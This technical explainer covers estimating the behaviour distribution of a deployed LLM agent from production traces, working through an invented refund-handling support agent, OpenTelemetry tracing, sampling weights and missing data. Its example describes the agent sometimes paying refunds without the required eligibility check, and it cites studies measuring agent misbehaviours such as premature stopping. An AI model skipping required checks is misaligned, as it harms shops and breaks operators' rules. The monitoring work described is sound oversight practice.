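# Specifying how a deployed LLM agent actually behaves, from its production traces

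## What a specification of observed behaviour is

A behavioural distribution specification is a statistical description of what a deployed LLM agent does on the inputs it actually receives. It gives how often the agent takes each action, in what order, and in response to what kinds of request, with the uncertainty of each figure. It does not include a judgment of whether the behaviour is right. The name is not standard. Engineers also use the terms behavioural baselines, fingerprints, log analysis and specification mining for overlapping methods.

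Operators usually know how often their agent succeeds, but *Agent Behavior Maps* (Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents with similar success rates can follow different action sequences. For example, a support agent that reads the rules before paying a refund and one that pays the same refund on a guess will score the same until a guess is wrong.

### Agents, traces and sessions

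A large language model (LLM) is a program that generates text piece by piece, sampling each piece from a probability distribution over what could come next. An agent is an LLM with tools attached. It "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", as Willison (2025) puts it in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*. A tool is a software function, such as a database query. The model uses a tool by writing a tool call, which is a structured request containing the tool's name and arguments. The program around the model, often called the harness, runs the function and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The loop ends when the model writes a final answer or the harness stops it.

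From here on, the example is an invented agent that answers customers on behalf of online shops. Everything it does falls under five activities: `lookup_order` reads an order record, `check_policy` fetches the refund eligibility rules, `issue_refund` pays the money back, `escalate` hands the case to a person, and `reply` sends the customer a message.

Suppose a customer writes that a jacket arrived with a broken zip and asks for a refund. The agent looks up the order, checks eligibility, issues the refund and replies. The trace is the record of that run, including the model calls, the tool calls, their results and the messages exchanged. Each timed step in the trace is a span. In OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, a span holds a name, a start and end time, and the identifiers of its trace and parent span (OpenTelemetry documentation, *Traces*). The root span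 has no parent and covers the whole operation, which in this example is the run. The call to `lookup_order` is a child of the root span.

Usage of these terms varies. The AI developer Anthropic treats "transcript", "trace" and "trajectory" as synonyms and distinguishes them from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. In its example, a flight-booking agent's last message says the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Similarly, the support agent may reply "Your refund is on its way", but the customer gets the money only if `issue_refund` ran and succeeded.

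A session is all the traces from one user's attempt to get something done. If the jacket's owner returns two hours later with a photograph of the zip, the second run is a new trace in the same session. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* include a conversation identifier that can link the two traces if the customer continues in the same thread. Sessions are the default unit of counting here because a customer who writes four times about one jacket has one refund problem, and counting traces would give that problem four times the weight.

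Statistical analysis usually requires reducing a trace to a simpler form. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) write a trace as a series of messages (m₁, …, m_T) and apply a function φ that maps each message to one symbol from a finite alphabet, which produces an activity sequence. In the jacket example, keeping only the agent's own steps gives the sequence `lookup_order`, `check_policy`, `issue_refund`, `reply`. Alphabets of 6 to 42 symbols were enough for their twelve public datasets.

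The support agent handles 40,000 sessions in four weeks, 200 from each of 200 client shops. Order-status questions make up 60% (24,000 sessions), refund requests 30% (12,000) and everything else 10% (4,000). These four weeks are the baseline window, the period of traffic from which the operator estimates the specification.

### The quantity to estimate

Three variables define the object. X is the input: what the customer writes and the order it concerns. C is the configuration, meaning everything the operator can change that affects behaviour, from the model version and the prompts to the tools, the retrieval data and the sampling settings. B is the behaviour, which can be anything computable from the trace: a yes-or-no feature such as "checked eligibility", a count of tool calls, or the whole activity sequence. The specification estimates

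P(B | X, C),

the probability of each behaviour given the input and the configuration. It has to be a probability because the model samples its text, so the same message sent twice to the same agent can produce two different runs.

Production traffic almost never contains the same free-text message twice, and one run per message is too little to estimate anything about that message. The operator therefore sorts inputs into request types, written K, and estimates P(B | K = k, C) for each type k. For a yes-or-no feature the plain estimate is a fraction. If 11,280 of the 12,000 refund sessions contain an eligibility check, the estimated rate is 94%. The overall rate is the average of the rates by type, weighted by how common each type is in the real input distribution P(X):

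P(B | C) = Σₖ P(K = k) · P(B | K = k, C).

The rate for each type is an average over the inputs of that type. "Refund request" covers both a customer whose zip broke and one who changed their mind after six weeks, and the agent may well check eligibility more often for one than for the other. If the mix of these requests changes, the 94% rate can change too. Finer types reduce this problem but leave fewer sessions in each type.

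*How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026) gives a small example of a distribution of this kind, comparing the share of each type of action in 100 public traces from each of three agents. Executing actions made up 29.5% of the total for SWE-Agent, 20.3% for AG2 and 17.3% for HyperAgent. Reflecting actions made up 3.7%, 0.8% and 4.7% respectively. The shares are calculated over individual annotated actions, so longer traces count for more, and the figures would differ if every trace had equal weight.

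### Why a rate needs its population and its configuration

For simplicity, suppose the support agent calls `check_policy` only in refund sessions. The share of all sessions with a check is then the share of sessions that involve refunds multiplied by the share of refund sessions with a check.

| Period | Refund share of sessions | Refund sessions with a check | All sessions with a check |
|---|---|---|---|
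| Baseline window | 30% | 94% | 28.2% |
| More refund requests, same agent | 50% | 94% | 47.0% |
| More refund requests, changed agent | 40% | 70.5% | 28.2% |

After a season of gift returns, the overall figure could rise from 28.2% to 47% without any change in the agent. This is an input shift, in which users ask for different things but the agent responds to each type of request as before. The last row shows a more dangerous change, a behaviour shift, where the agent responds differently to the same kind of request. The agent now skips the check in 29.5% of refund sessions, up from 6%, but the overall figure is unchanged because refund traffic has also grown.

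Reliability engineers faced this problem long before there were agents. *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) says that one of the main problems of reliability testing is that the result holds only for the pattern of use in the tests. To correct for this, Bishop rescales a worst-case bound according to how much more or less often each segment of the code runs under the new pattern.

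A usable figure therefore states whom it covers. For example, Anthropic's report on its coding agent, Claude Code, states that it covers about 400,000 interactive sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. This gives the unit, the period and how concentrated the data are, at fewer than two sessions per person on average. The support agent's 40,000 sessions come from only 200 shops. Sessions from one shop share a catalogue and a refund policy, so they carry less information than 40,000 unrelated sessions would.

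Exclusion rules also help define the population. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) uses 345,667 trajectories from 21 benchmarks, after excluding, among others, runs with fewer than five steps and multi-agent runs. Those rules make sense for a study of long tasks, but applied to the support agent, they could remove most order-status sessions, which take only one lookup and one reply.

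The configuration matters for the same reason. If an agent checked eligibility in 97% of refund sessions before a prompt change in the middle of the four-week window, and in 91% after it, the overall rate with even traffic would be 94%, which describes neither version of the agent. Which part of the configuration matters most is less settled. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* controls for task and harness and finds stable structure in behaviour that belongs to the underlying model. Cho and colleagues lean towards the harness. They built one finite-state model (a map of which step can follow which) from the traces of four LLMs on a customer-service benchmark, and it could replay all four LLMs' runs in full.

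These findings are compatible because the replay test checks only whether one step can follow another, not how often a model takes it. A map that pools the routes of four models will also tend to fit each of them. Models can share every route and still differ widely in which they prefer, and the specification measures those preferences, so the operator has to record both the model and the harness. The OpenTelemetry conventions have fields for the agent version, the model and the sampling temperature, but recording the system instructions is opt-in, so traces may lack the prompt if the operator doesn't change that setting.

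### Description and prescription

The shops' policy is to always check eligibility before a refund. In the baseline window, the agent does so in 94% of refund sessions and does not in the other 720.

The "always" belongs in the specification of intended behaviour, which states what the agent should do and may be written as a policy, a behaviour contract or a rule in the system prompt, while the 94% belongs in the description of observed behaviour. If an operator enters "always" as the expected behaviour, every later measurement will show a violation, and the operator will have trouble telling the usual 6% of unchecked refunds from a rise to 20%. If the operator instead treats 94% as the standard, they have in effect approved 720 unchecked refunds every four weeks.

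The 94% does not explain the gap either. The agent may lose track of the rule in long conversations, in which case it needs fixing. Or the order record may already show that the return window is open, in which case the separate check is redundant and the policy may need rewording. To find out which, someone has to read the traces of the 720 sessions and compare them with what the shops want.

Program verification has a close parallel. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Model Checking*, use language models to propose a contract for each function, stating what it requires and what it guarantees. They warn that a contract inferred from the function's body alone can present an implementation error as intended behaviour. Their system therefore also examines the code that calls the function and records any conflict between the two sources. Traces need a similar outside source. If the support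 agent had never checked eligibility, its traces would show a stable rate of 0%, and nothing in them would reveal the error.

Checking traces against a standard is separate from describing behaviour and has its own tools. OpenAI's *Trace grading* describes one that attaches scores or labels to a trace to assess correctness, quality or adherence to expectations. Grading and description can use the same traces, and a description can include a grade as another behaviour feature and report its rate.

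### Ancestors in software engineering

Recording what a system does without first deciding what it should do is an old practice. In *Characterization Testing*, Feathers explains it with a small function that seems to strip tags from text. The programmer writes a test with a deliberately wrong expected value, runs it, and finds the function's actual return value in the failure message. The programmer then pastes that value into the test so that it passes. ploeh blog's *empirical characterization testing* (2025) describes the same method and adds that the recorded behaviour need not be correct or desirable.

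Feathers describes fixing a bug early in his career and then hearing complaints from users who had come to depend on the bug. He writes that once a system is in production, "in a way, it becomes its own specification". The basic aim is therefore to know when existing behaviour changes, whether or not anyone thinks that behaviour is right.

Exact expected values do not carry over to tests of an agent's behaviour. If the support agent checks eligibility on 94% of refund requests, a test that it does so on a given request would fail about one time in seventeen with nothing changed. Ten such tests would all pass only 54% of the time. The tests have to compare rates instead, with a tolerance band.

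Specification mining learns a description from many runs at once. In *Mining Specifications*, Ammons, Bodík and Larus recorded how programs use an interface, such as the order in which they open, use and close a network connection. Assuming that common behaviour is often correct, they fitted a probabilistic automaton, a diagram of states in which each transition has a weight for how often the runs take it. They then removed the rarely used transitions and discarded the weights, and a person inspected the result.

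This is very close to a behavioural distribution specification up to the removal step. Ammons and colleagues state the learning problem as finding a distribution within a set distance of the true one. But they wanted the correct protocol, so they treated rare paths as noise. The support agent's path to a refund without a check is rare, and it is the one the operator most needs to see. Their method also depends on a finite alphabet, which they obtained by giving the objects in each call standard names. Free text can't be renamed this way, so somebody has to decide which messages count as the same.

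Daikon, a tool from the same period, looks for properties that held in every observed run, such as a variable that never went below zero. In *The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants*, Ernst, Perkins and colleagues (2007) apply it to a stack, a simple data structure. Daikon reported, among other properties, that no stored element is ever null. The stack had no such requirement, but the test program had never put a null on it. Ernst and colleagues explain that a specification derived from runs reflects the program's goal, its implementation and the inputs it received. An agent's traces also reflect all three, which is the reason for conditioning on X and C. However, the method handles random behaviour badly, because a single exception refutes an invariant. Daikon would not report "checks eligibility before a refund", which was true in 11,280 of 12,000 sessions.

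The concept of an input distribution comes from reliability engineering. *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (Musa, 1993) defines an operational profile as a "quantitative characterization of how a system will be used". In part of a telephone system's profile shown in slides by Musa (1999), an answered voice call with no pager has probability 0.18, an unanswered one 0.17, and a fax call 0.15. The support agent's profile is 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, which are the weights in the formula for the overall rate. A telephone system can identify which operation it is performing, but customers' messages arrive without labels, and a customer can ask where a parcel is and demand a refund for it in the same message. The operator therefore has to define the categories and sort messages into them, with some error.

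### What operators use it for

One use is to find behaviour that nobody thought to look for. OpenAI has published a worked example that reduces thousands of agent events to a few recurring patterns, then examines one of them to find where a person should look. *Insights Generator* (2026) adds a check on such patterns, in which an LLM agent tests a hypothesis about the traces on the whole corpus or a large sample and reports it as confirmed, refuted or inconclusive. The agent's instructions forbid generalising from fewer than 20 traces in a comparison and allow high confidence only with more than 100.

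Detecting change requires the same measurement at two or more times. *Wink* (2026) uses production traces from coding agents to measure how common misbehaviours are and how their rates change over time. These misbehaviours include switching back and forth between the same tools and stopping too early. Language models calibrated on human-annotated samples classify the misbehaviours. According to *Wink*, benchmark collections are too small for these measurements.

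The specification also helps operators choose tests. Under Musa's rule of allocating test cases according to use, a suite of 100 cases for the support agent would hold 60 order-status questions, 30 refund requests and 10 others. An operator worried about money might include more refund cases and reweight the results afterwards. *TraceDance* (2026) builds benchmarks directly from deployment traces, with rubrics for whether a model responds appropriately to the recorded situation. These tests catch failures that a success rate misses, such as an operation that succeeds but exposes credentials.

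The most ambitious use is to forecast the effect of a release that changes the configuration from C to C′. The operator keeps the weights P(K = k) from the baseline window, replays recorded inputs through the new version to estimate P(B | K = k, C′), and combines the two in the same formula. If a candidate prompt raised the check rate on replayed refund requests to 99%, the forecast for four weeks of unchanged traffic would be 120 refund sessions without a check, down from 720. Fujikawa and colleagues avoid new runs of the target agent by computing how probable each model makes the actions in a shared set of recorded runs and using those figures as coordinates. Across 100 LLMs, coordinates from ALFWorld, a simulated household, helped to predict performance. A forecast for live traffic also assumes that customers will keep asking for the same things, but an agent that grants refunds more readily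 may soon receive more requests for them.

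## Collecting traces that represent the traffic

The 94% check rate depends on the operator having a complete trace of each of the 12,000 refund sessions. Many trace stores are set up for debugging, where it makes sense to keep failures and discard most other traces. OpenTelemetry describes this filtering as a way for developers to see only the traces that interest them, such as those with errors or long delays. But estimating a rate requires more, because every session must have a known chance of reaching the store.

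### What each record has to contain

Each missing field rules out some analysis, and the operator usually can't recover the field later.

| Field | What the operator cannot do without it |
|---|---|
| Customer's messages | Sort sessions into request types, or replay them |
| Agent's messages | Find out what the agent promised the customer |
| Tool names, in order | Compute check rates or activity sequences |
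| Tool arguments | See whether the agent refunded the right order and the right amount |
| Tool results | See whether the agent paid a refund after `check_policy` returned "not eligible" |
| Errors | Separate refunds that went through from refunds that failed |
| Session identifier | Count the jacket owner's two traces as one session |
| Customer and shop identifiers | Compare shops, or allow for the similarity of sessions from one shop |
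| Configuration, with version stamps | Connect a change in behaviour to a release |
| Chance that the store kept the session | Correct for sampling |

The configuration is the hardest of these to record, because parts of it can change without anyone touching the agent's code. For example, the provider can point a general model name at a newer version. OpenTelemetry has separate fields for the model that the application requested (e.g. `gpt-4`) and the model that answered (e.g. `gpt-4-0613`), and only the second changes in this case. The documents that the agent searches can also change. A data source field identifies the collection, but that identifier can stay the same after a shop rewrites its refund policy, so the operator needs to add a version or a date for the content.

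Prompts are easier to handle. An operator who does not want the full text in every trace can record a hash instead (a short code computed from the text, which changes if the text changes) and store the full text of each version once, outside the traces. The hash shows which prompt each session ran on.

### What OpenTelemetry captures by default

OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI set standard names for spans and for attributes, the named values attached to a span. An `invoke_agent` span covers a run of the agent, a model span covers one call to the LLM, and an `execute_tool` span covers one tool call. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* requires a model span to include the operation and the provider, the requested model and the conversation identifier if they are available, and an error type if the operation failed. It recommends several more attributes,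 including the reason the model stopped and the number of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes).

As with the system instructions, operators must opt in to record the customer's messages, the model's messages, the tool definitions, and the arguments and results of tool calls. OpenTelemetry gives size and sensitivity as the reasons. By default, an operator therefore gets the names of the tools but none of the text.

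For the support agent, the defaults are enough to find how often `check_policy` comes before `issue_refund`. Finding the 94% also requires the messages, because it is a share of refund requests, and some customers ask for a refund and don't get one. Without the messages, their sessions can look just like order-status questions.

Operators who opt in can put the content on the spans or in a separate store, with a reference on the span. OpenTelemetry recommends the separate store for production systems where volume or sensitivity is a concern, since operators can then give it its own access controls. If a tracing library supports a function for uploading content, it should run that function for every model call, whether or not the sampler keeps the span. The content store may therefore hold conversations that are missing from the trace store, which helps operators find out what sampling removed.

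These conventions are not stable yet. In June 2026, version 1.42.0 of OpenTelemetry's general conventions moved them to their own repository (Datadog, *OpenTelemetry News*, 2026), and the old page now only directs readers there (OpenTelemetry, *Moved*). On 21 August 2026, the new repository still had "Development" status and no official release (Wang, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, 2026). Datadog's monthly summaries up to October mention no stable release either.

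Names in the conventions therefore still change. Greptime (2026) lists the changes by version: 1.37 replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, and 1.41 made the tool's name a required part of a tool span's name. After an upgrade, a query that uses an old name finds nothing. Groves (2026) warns that such mismatches put zeros on dashboards without raising an error (*OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild*). If an upgrade halfway through the baseline window hid every `check_policy` span from the operator's query, the measured check rate would fall from 94% to 47% even though the agent's behavior had not changed. The record should therefore also include the version of the tracing library.

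Libraries also differ in how closely they follow the conventions. In Groves's survey, OpenLIT recorded tool calls as attributes on the parent span instead of giving each its own span, and Spring AI wrote every value as text, including token counts. Some tool calls have no span until a developer adds one, because the application's own code runs the tool and automatic tracing may not cover it. `issue_refund` is a likely example for an agent like this one.

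### Sampling, and how to undo it

A sampler decides which traces reach the store. OpenTelemetry's *Sampling* describes two methods. Head sampling decides as early as possible, usually by keeping a fixed random percentage of traces, which preserves the proportions in the traffic apart from chance variation. Tail sampling waits until most or all of a trace's spans are in, then applies rules such as "keep every trace with an error", which change those proportions by design.

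Suppose 2,000 of the support agent's 40,000 sessions contain an error, such as a tool call that timed out. The store keeps all 2,000 and a random 10% of the other 38,000.

| Sessions | In the traffic | Chance of being kept | In the store | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With an error | 2,000 | 100% | 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 |
| Without an error | 38,000 | 10% | 3,800 | 10 | 38,000 |
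| All | 40,000 | | 5,800 | | 40,000 |

Errors make up 34% of the stored sessions but 5% of the traffic. To recover the 5%, the operator weights each stored session by the inverse of its chance of being kept. If πᵢ is that chance for session i, and yᵢ is 1 when the session has the feature of interest and 0 when it doesn't, the estimate is

rate = Σᵢ wᵢyᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ, with wᵢ = 1/πᵢ.

Here that gives 2,000 / 40,000, or 5%. The method works because a session with a 10% chance of being kept counts as ten sessions if it is kept and zero if it isn't, so on average it counts once, as it would if the store had kept everything. OpenTelemetry's *TraceState Handling* calls the weight the "adjusted count", so a span kept with 25% probability has an adjusted count of 4.

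The same distortion affects behaviours that have no obvious connection with errors. Suppose that 1,000 of the 12,000 refund sessions contain an error, and that the agent often pays without a check after a failed tool call. It skips the check in 280 of those sessions and in 440 of the other 11,000, for the same total of 720 as before. The store then holds 2,100 refund sessions (1,000 with errors and 1,100 without), of which 324 (280 plus 44) lack a check. The unweighted check rate is 84.6%, while the weighted rate is still 94%.

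#### When the weights fail

Weighting cannot correct for the loss of sessions that had no chance of being kept. If a rule drops every session shorter than three seconds, the weighted rate describes only the longer ones. A sample can also miss a rare behaviour by chance. If ten of the 38,000 error-free sessions contain the behaviour, a 10% sample will miss all ten about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

The weights also fail if nobody recorded each session's chance of being kept. A tail sampler that can't keep up with the traffic may fall back to a simpler method, according to OpenTelemetry. If the support agent's sampler keeps 2% of error-free sessions instead of 10% during a busy afternoon, those sessions need a weight of 50. With a weight of 10, the afternoon counts for a fifth of what it should, and busy afternoons may well have a different mix of requests. Newer versions of OpenTelemetry can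 record on each span how much sampling it has been through, which the project says allows reliable estimates of span counts. Where that record is absent, the Go library documented on pkg.go.dev returns an adjusted count, or weight, of 0, so a program that adds up the weights will drop those sessions without warning.

When several sampling rules apply to one session, its weight has to reflect all of them. Suppose a head sampler keeps half of all sessions, and a tail sampler then keeps every remaining session with an error and independently samples 10% of the error-free ones. An error-free session has a 5% chance of being kept, so its weight is 20. A session with an error has a 50% chance, so its weight is 2.

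Sampling can also split sessions, because samplers usually select individual traces, while the unit here is the session. If the sampler keeps each trace independently with a 10% chance, a session with two traces has a 1% chance of arriving whole and an 18% chance of arriving with one trace missing. The operator can avoid this by making one sampling decision per session, for example by computing the random number from the session identifier.

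#### Whether to sample at all

Many agents have too little traffic to need sampling. OpenTelemetry recommends considering sampling from about 1,000 traces per second and perhaps avoiding it at tens of small traces per second or fewer. The support agent's 40,000 sessions in four weeks come to about one a minute. MLflow's *Sampling Strategies for Distributed Systems Observability* advises against any sampling when tracing LLM and agent calls.

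Agent traces are much larger than ordinary traces because each model call can repeat the whole conversation. If storage is a problem, the operator can keep a small record of every session, with its tool names, errors, identifiers and configuration, and store the text for only a random subset. The operator can then use all the traffic to compute the check rate among sessions with a refund payment. Only features that depend on the text need sampling weights.

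### How else a log misrepresents traffic

Even with sampling turned off, the log can differ from the traffic in several ways, and each affects particular figures.

**Truncated content.** Messages can exceed the size limits of the system that stores them, and the conventions let libraries shorten them. Long messages lose the most text, so anything that tends to come late in them will look rarer than it is. If the agent states the refund conditions at the end of a long reply, a fixed length limit will remove them from the replies that needed the most explanation. The operator should store the original length alongside the text, so that analysts can treat the missing part as unknown instead of assuming the agent never wrote it.

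**Lost child spans.** If the `check_policy` span is lost, a session that ran the check looks like an unchecked refund. Suppose that each of the 11,280 refund sessions with a check contains one such span and that 2% of these spans never arrive. The measured check rate falls to 92.1%, and the number of apparently unchecked sessions rises from 720 to about 946, almost a quarter of which did run the check.

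The application, the tracing library, the collector that forwards the data, and the final store can each drop spans silently, according to Uptrace's *OpenTelemetry Troubleshooting*. Sampling can also leave traces incomplete, because services that make independent sampling decisions keep different sets of spans from the same trace. OpenTelemetry's *TraceState* specifies a shared source of randomness to keep those decisions consistent.

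Stored messages help here because they contain a second record of each tool call. The model's request appears in its output with a call identifier, and the result appears with the same identifier in the input to the next model call. If the messages contain a `check_policy` call but no span has its identifier, the check happened but its span was lost.

**Broken session links.** Monitoring products group traces by conversation identifier, and Honeycomb requires one on every span in a conversation. Tracing libraries fill it in only when they have it readily available, so an application that manages its own conversation history may have to add it. Suppose the jacket's owner asks for a refund in one trace, and the agent checks eligibility and requests a photograph. In the next trace, the owner sends the photograph and the agent pays. If the link between the traces breaks, the check and the refund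 appear in separate sessions, and the agent seems to have paid without checking eligibility.

**Retries and duplicates.** A harness may repeat a tool call that timed out, and each attempt can have its own span. Groves describes how an add-on tracing library can also record the same steps as the framework's built-in tracing, so that every span appears twice. Duplicates don't affect a yes-or-no feature such as "checked eligibility", but they double the number of tool calls. They matter most for `issue_refund`, where two spans might mean two payments or one payment that two libraries recorded. If the spans have different call identifiers, the model issued the call twice. If the identifier is the same, the span times and the payment records should show whether the harness ran the tool again.

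**Unfinished sessions.** A customer who requests a refund on the last day of the baseline window may send a photograph two days later, so at the end of the window the session looks like an abandoned request. Difficult cases take longer, so they are more likely to be incomplete. The operator can treat a session as ended after, say, 72 hours of silence, assign each session to the window in which it began, and wait until the last ones have ended before counting. Crashed runs need separate handling because tracing libraries normally send a span when it ends. A crash can therefore leave child spans without a root span, and a query that starts from root spans will miss the run.

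**Test and bot traffic.** If a monitoring script asks the support agent about a test order every ten minutes, it adds 4,032 sessions in four weeks. Order-status questions then rise from 60% to 64% of sessions, and refund requests fall from 30% to 27%. The script also sends the same message each time, so the agent will seem more consistent than it is with customers. The operator should mark its own test traffic when sending it and filter it out during analysis. Outside bots aren't marked, so the operator has to look for signs such as identical wording or messages sent faster than a person could type, and will sometimes remove a real customer by mistake.

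### Privacy rules as a source of missing data

Agent traces contain names, addresses and complaints, and operators have good reasons, often legal ones, to limit what they keep. Each limit excludes part of the traffic from the stored traces, and the excluded part is rarely a random sample.

When storing messages requires consent, the effect on the sample depends on which customers agree. Suppose that 80% of customers with order-status or other questions consent, but only 50% of customers with refund requests do. The store then holds 28,400 sessions, of which 21% are refund requests instead of 30%. Weighting each session by the inverse of its group's consent rate (1.25 for the first group and 2 for the second) would correct this, but the operator has to estimate those rates, which requires counting refund requests among customers whose messages it may not read. If customers choose a topic from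 a menu before they write, the operator may be able to count the choices without storing any text.

This correction assumes that, within a request type, consent is unrelated to the agent's behaviour. Statisticians call data "missing at random" when whether they are missing depends only on what the analyst has recorded. The assumption would fail if customers with doubtful claims refused consent more often than customers with broken zips, and the agent checked eligibility more often for one group than for the other. Stored data from consenting customers cannot show whether this happens, however much is collected.

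The operator can still calculate how much the missing sessions could change the rate. Suppose that 20 of the 200 shops, accounting for 1,200 of the 12,000 refund sessions, forbid any storage of traces, and that the agent checks eligibility in 94% of the remaining 10,800. If it never checked in the missing sessions, the overall rate would be 84.6%, and if it always did, 94.6%. Without further assumptions, the operator knows only that the rate lies between those two figures. The range is ten percentage points wide because 10% of the sessions are missing. A small audited sample from the excluded shops would narrow it, if their contracts allow one, but collecting more sessions from the other 180 shops would not.

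Redaction removes parts of a trace. If a program replaces every order number with the same placeholder, the operator can no longer tell whether the agent refunded the order that the customer asked about. Replacing each order number with its own code, used consistently throughout a session, hides the number but keeps the link. Redaction also affects replay, because an agent that receives a placeholder instead of the order number a customer typed may behave differently. Computing the behaviour features before redacting the text avoids part of the problem, but only for features that somebody has already thought of.

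A short retention period removes the older data. If the trace store deletes message text after 14 days, an analysis at the end of the four-week window has text only for the second half. In the earlier example, where the prompt changed mid-window, the operator could read only the conversations that ran on the new prompt. Individual deletion requests remove less data but may come mostly from dissatisfied customers, whose sessions matter more than most. If the law and the customer's request permit it, the operator can keep an anonymous count of deleted sessions by day and shop to measure how many are missing.

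European Union law limits how long operators may keep personal data in traces and, for some agents, sets a minimum period for keeping logs. The General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, forbids keeping personal data in identifiable form for longer than its purpose requires. The AI Act of 2024 sets the minimum for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Organisations that use these systems must keep the automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. An agent that answers questions about parcels would not normally fall in that class. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, so operators of high-risk agents should check which date applies to them.

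### Checks before any analysis

Most of these faults can't be detected from the traces alone, because a missing session leaves no record in them. Similarly, an empty dashboard can mean either that nothing happened or that the system has stopped reporting, as a preview of a post on OpenTelemetry's blog notes (OpenTelemetry, 2026). The operator therefore needs to compare the traces with records from another source.

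- **Session counts against gateway logs, by day and by shop.** A gateway is a server through which an application sends its model calls. A total can match by accident if duplicates make up for losses, so the breakdown matters. Wang cautions that a gateway sees only the traffic that passes through it, which leaves out tools that the agent runs locally and any calls that bypass it.
- **Token counts against the model provider's bill.** The conventions count cached tokens as part of the input, while a bill may list them separately, so the operator has to add them up the same way on both sides.
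- **Refunds against the payment system.** Every refund that the agent paid should match one successful `issue_refund` span. This is the strongest check available for the support agent, because the payment records don't depend on the tracing software at all.
- **The sum of the weights against the known total.** If the sampler keeps each of the 38,000 error-free sessions with an independent 10% chance, the weights should add up to within about 1,200 of 40,000 in 95% of cases. A larger difference suggests that the recorded chances are wrong.
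- **The structure of the raw spans.** The operator counts traces without a root span, tool calls without a matching span, repeated call identifiers, and sessions with no configuration stamp. For field names and types, Groves recommends looking at the raw data and using Weaver, an OpenTelemetry tool that checks attributes against the conventions.
- **Known sessions sent through the whole system.** The operator runs 100 scripted conversations, marked as tests, and looks for every expected span in the store. If some are missing, Uptrace suggests printing the spans directly from the application first, to find out whether the loss happens before or after they leave it.

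If the counts still disagree after these checks, the operator can treat the missing sessions like those from the 20 shops that forbid storage. Suppose the gateway shows 12,000 refund sessions, the store holds 11,640, and nobody can find the other 360. If the check rate is 94% among the stored sessions, the rate for all the traffic is between 91.2% and 94.2%, before any allowance for chance.

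## Turning traces into countable behaviours

To compute rates from complete traces, the operator must first decide what to count. This requires defining behaviour features, which describe what the agent did in a session, and request types, which describe what the customer wanted.

### Features that a rule can compute

Some features come from the structured part of the trace, so a short program can compute them for every session without interpreting any text.

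| Feature | Rule for the support agent | Where the rule goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tool used | The session contains a `check_policy` call | Counts a call that timed out |
| Argument value | Amount in `issue_refund` divided by the order total | A full refund for one item of three looks like an underpayment |
| Number of steps | Tool calls plus replies | Changes if a developer merges two tools into one |
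| Retries | The same tool and arguments again after an error | Misses a retry with slightly different arguments |
| Tokens | Sum over all model calls | Counts early messages again in every later call |
| Escalation | The session contains an `escalate` call | Misses a reply that tells the customer to phone the shop |
| Refusal | `check_policy` returned "not eligible" and no refund followed | Misses a refusal without a check |

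These rules take little compute and give the same answer every time, but small differences between rules change the rate. Suppose that in 240 of the 11,280 refund sessions with a check, the agent paid before checking. A rule that accepts a check anywhere in the session gives 94%, while one that requires it before any payment gives 92%. The shops care more about the second figure. The specification should therefore store each rule as code, with a version number.

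A numerical feature also needs a measure of spread as well as an average. An agent that always takes six steps has the same average as one that takes three steps half the time and nine the other half. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026), which identifies the model inside a coding agent from its behaviour, describes each set of six runs with 68 averages and 60 standard deviations. Because the three harnesses it covers have different tools, it first maps their records to shared roles, such as inspecting or modifying a file. The support agent's operator would need a similar mapping after renaming or splitting a tool.

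### Features that need interpretation

Rules based on tool names can't detect whether the agent promised a refund, blamed the courier or explained a refusal. Keyword search is a weak substitute, since searching for "unfortunately" finds some refusals but misses "the return window closed on 3 May". The operator needs a person or a judge (a language model with a written rubric) to label these features, and has to measure the judge's errors before relying on rates calculated from its labels.

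It helps to give the judge as little to do as possible. To find broken refund promises, for example, the judge only has to decide whether the agent told the customer a refund was on its way, and a rule can then check whether `issue_refund` succeeded. Oderinwale (2026), in *Agent trajectories as programs*, asked six language models structural questions about coding traces, such as whether one action followed another or never occurred. Measured against an exact search, their F1 scores ranged from 0.09 to 0.28 (F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1). A rule answers such questions correctly by construction, in about a microsecond.

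### How much detail to keep

An activity sequence can record only the name of each step, or both its name and its contents. Here is the jacket owner's session in both forms. The photograph arrived between the third and fourth steps.

| Step | Coarse encoding | Fine encoding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `lookup_order` | `lookup_order`, delivered nine days ago |
| 2 | `check_policy` | `check_policy`, eligible with a photograph |
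| 3 | `reply` | `reply`, asks for a photograph |
| 4 | `issue_refund` | `issue_refund`, full price |
| 5 | `reply` | `reply`, confirms the refund |

Five symbols can form 3,125 sequences of length five. Splitting each symbol into six variants raises that to 24.3 million. Many of the 12,000 refund sessions may then have a unique sequence, and a sequence that occurs only once gives no useful rate. Smaller groups also make changes harder to detect. If sessions were independent, we could estimate the 94% check rate to within about 0.4 percentage points from 12,000 sessions, but only to within about 6 points from 60.

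More seriously, the coarse form hides wrongly paid refunds. If `check_policy` had returned "not eligible" and the agent had paid anyway, the sequence would be the same. A sensible compromise is to add detail only where it changes the meaning of the behaviour. Splitting `check_policy` into "eligible" and "not eligible" exposes these refunds and takes six symbols instead of five.

Oderinwale derives the symbols from the data by adapting byte-pair encoding, a method used to build word fragments for language models. The method finds the pair of neighbouring actions that occurs most often, merges it into one new symbol, and repeats. In the support agent's traces, `lookup_order` followed by `check_policy` would probably merge early. To decide when to stop, Oderinwale used the V-measure, a score that is high when each merged procedure contains only actions that belong together and actions that belong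 together end up in the same procedure. The score levelled off between 128 and 256 symbols and peaked at 192.

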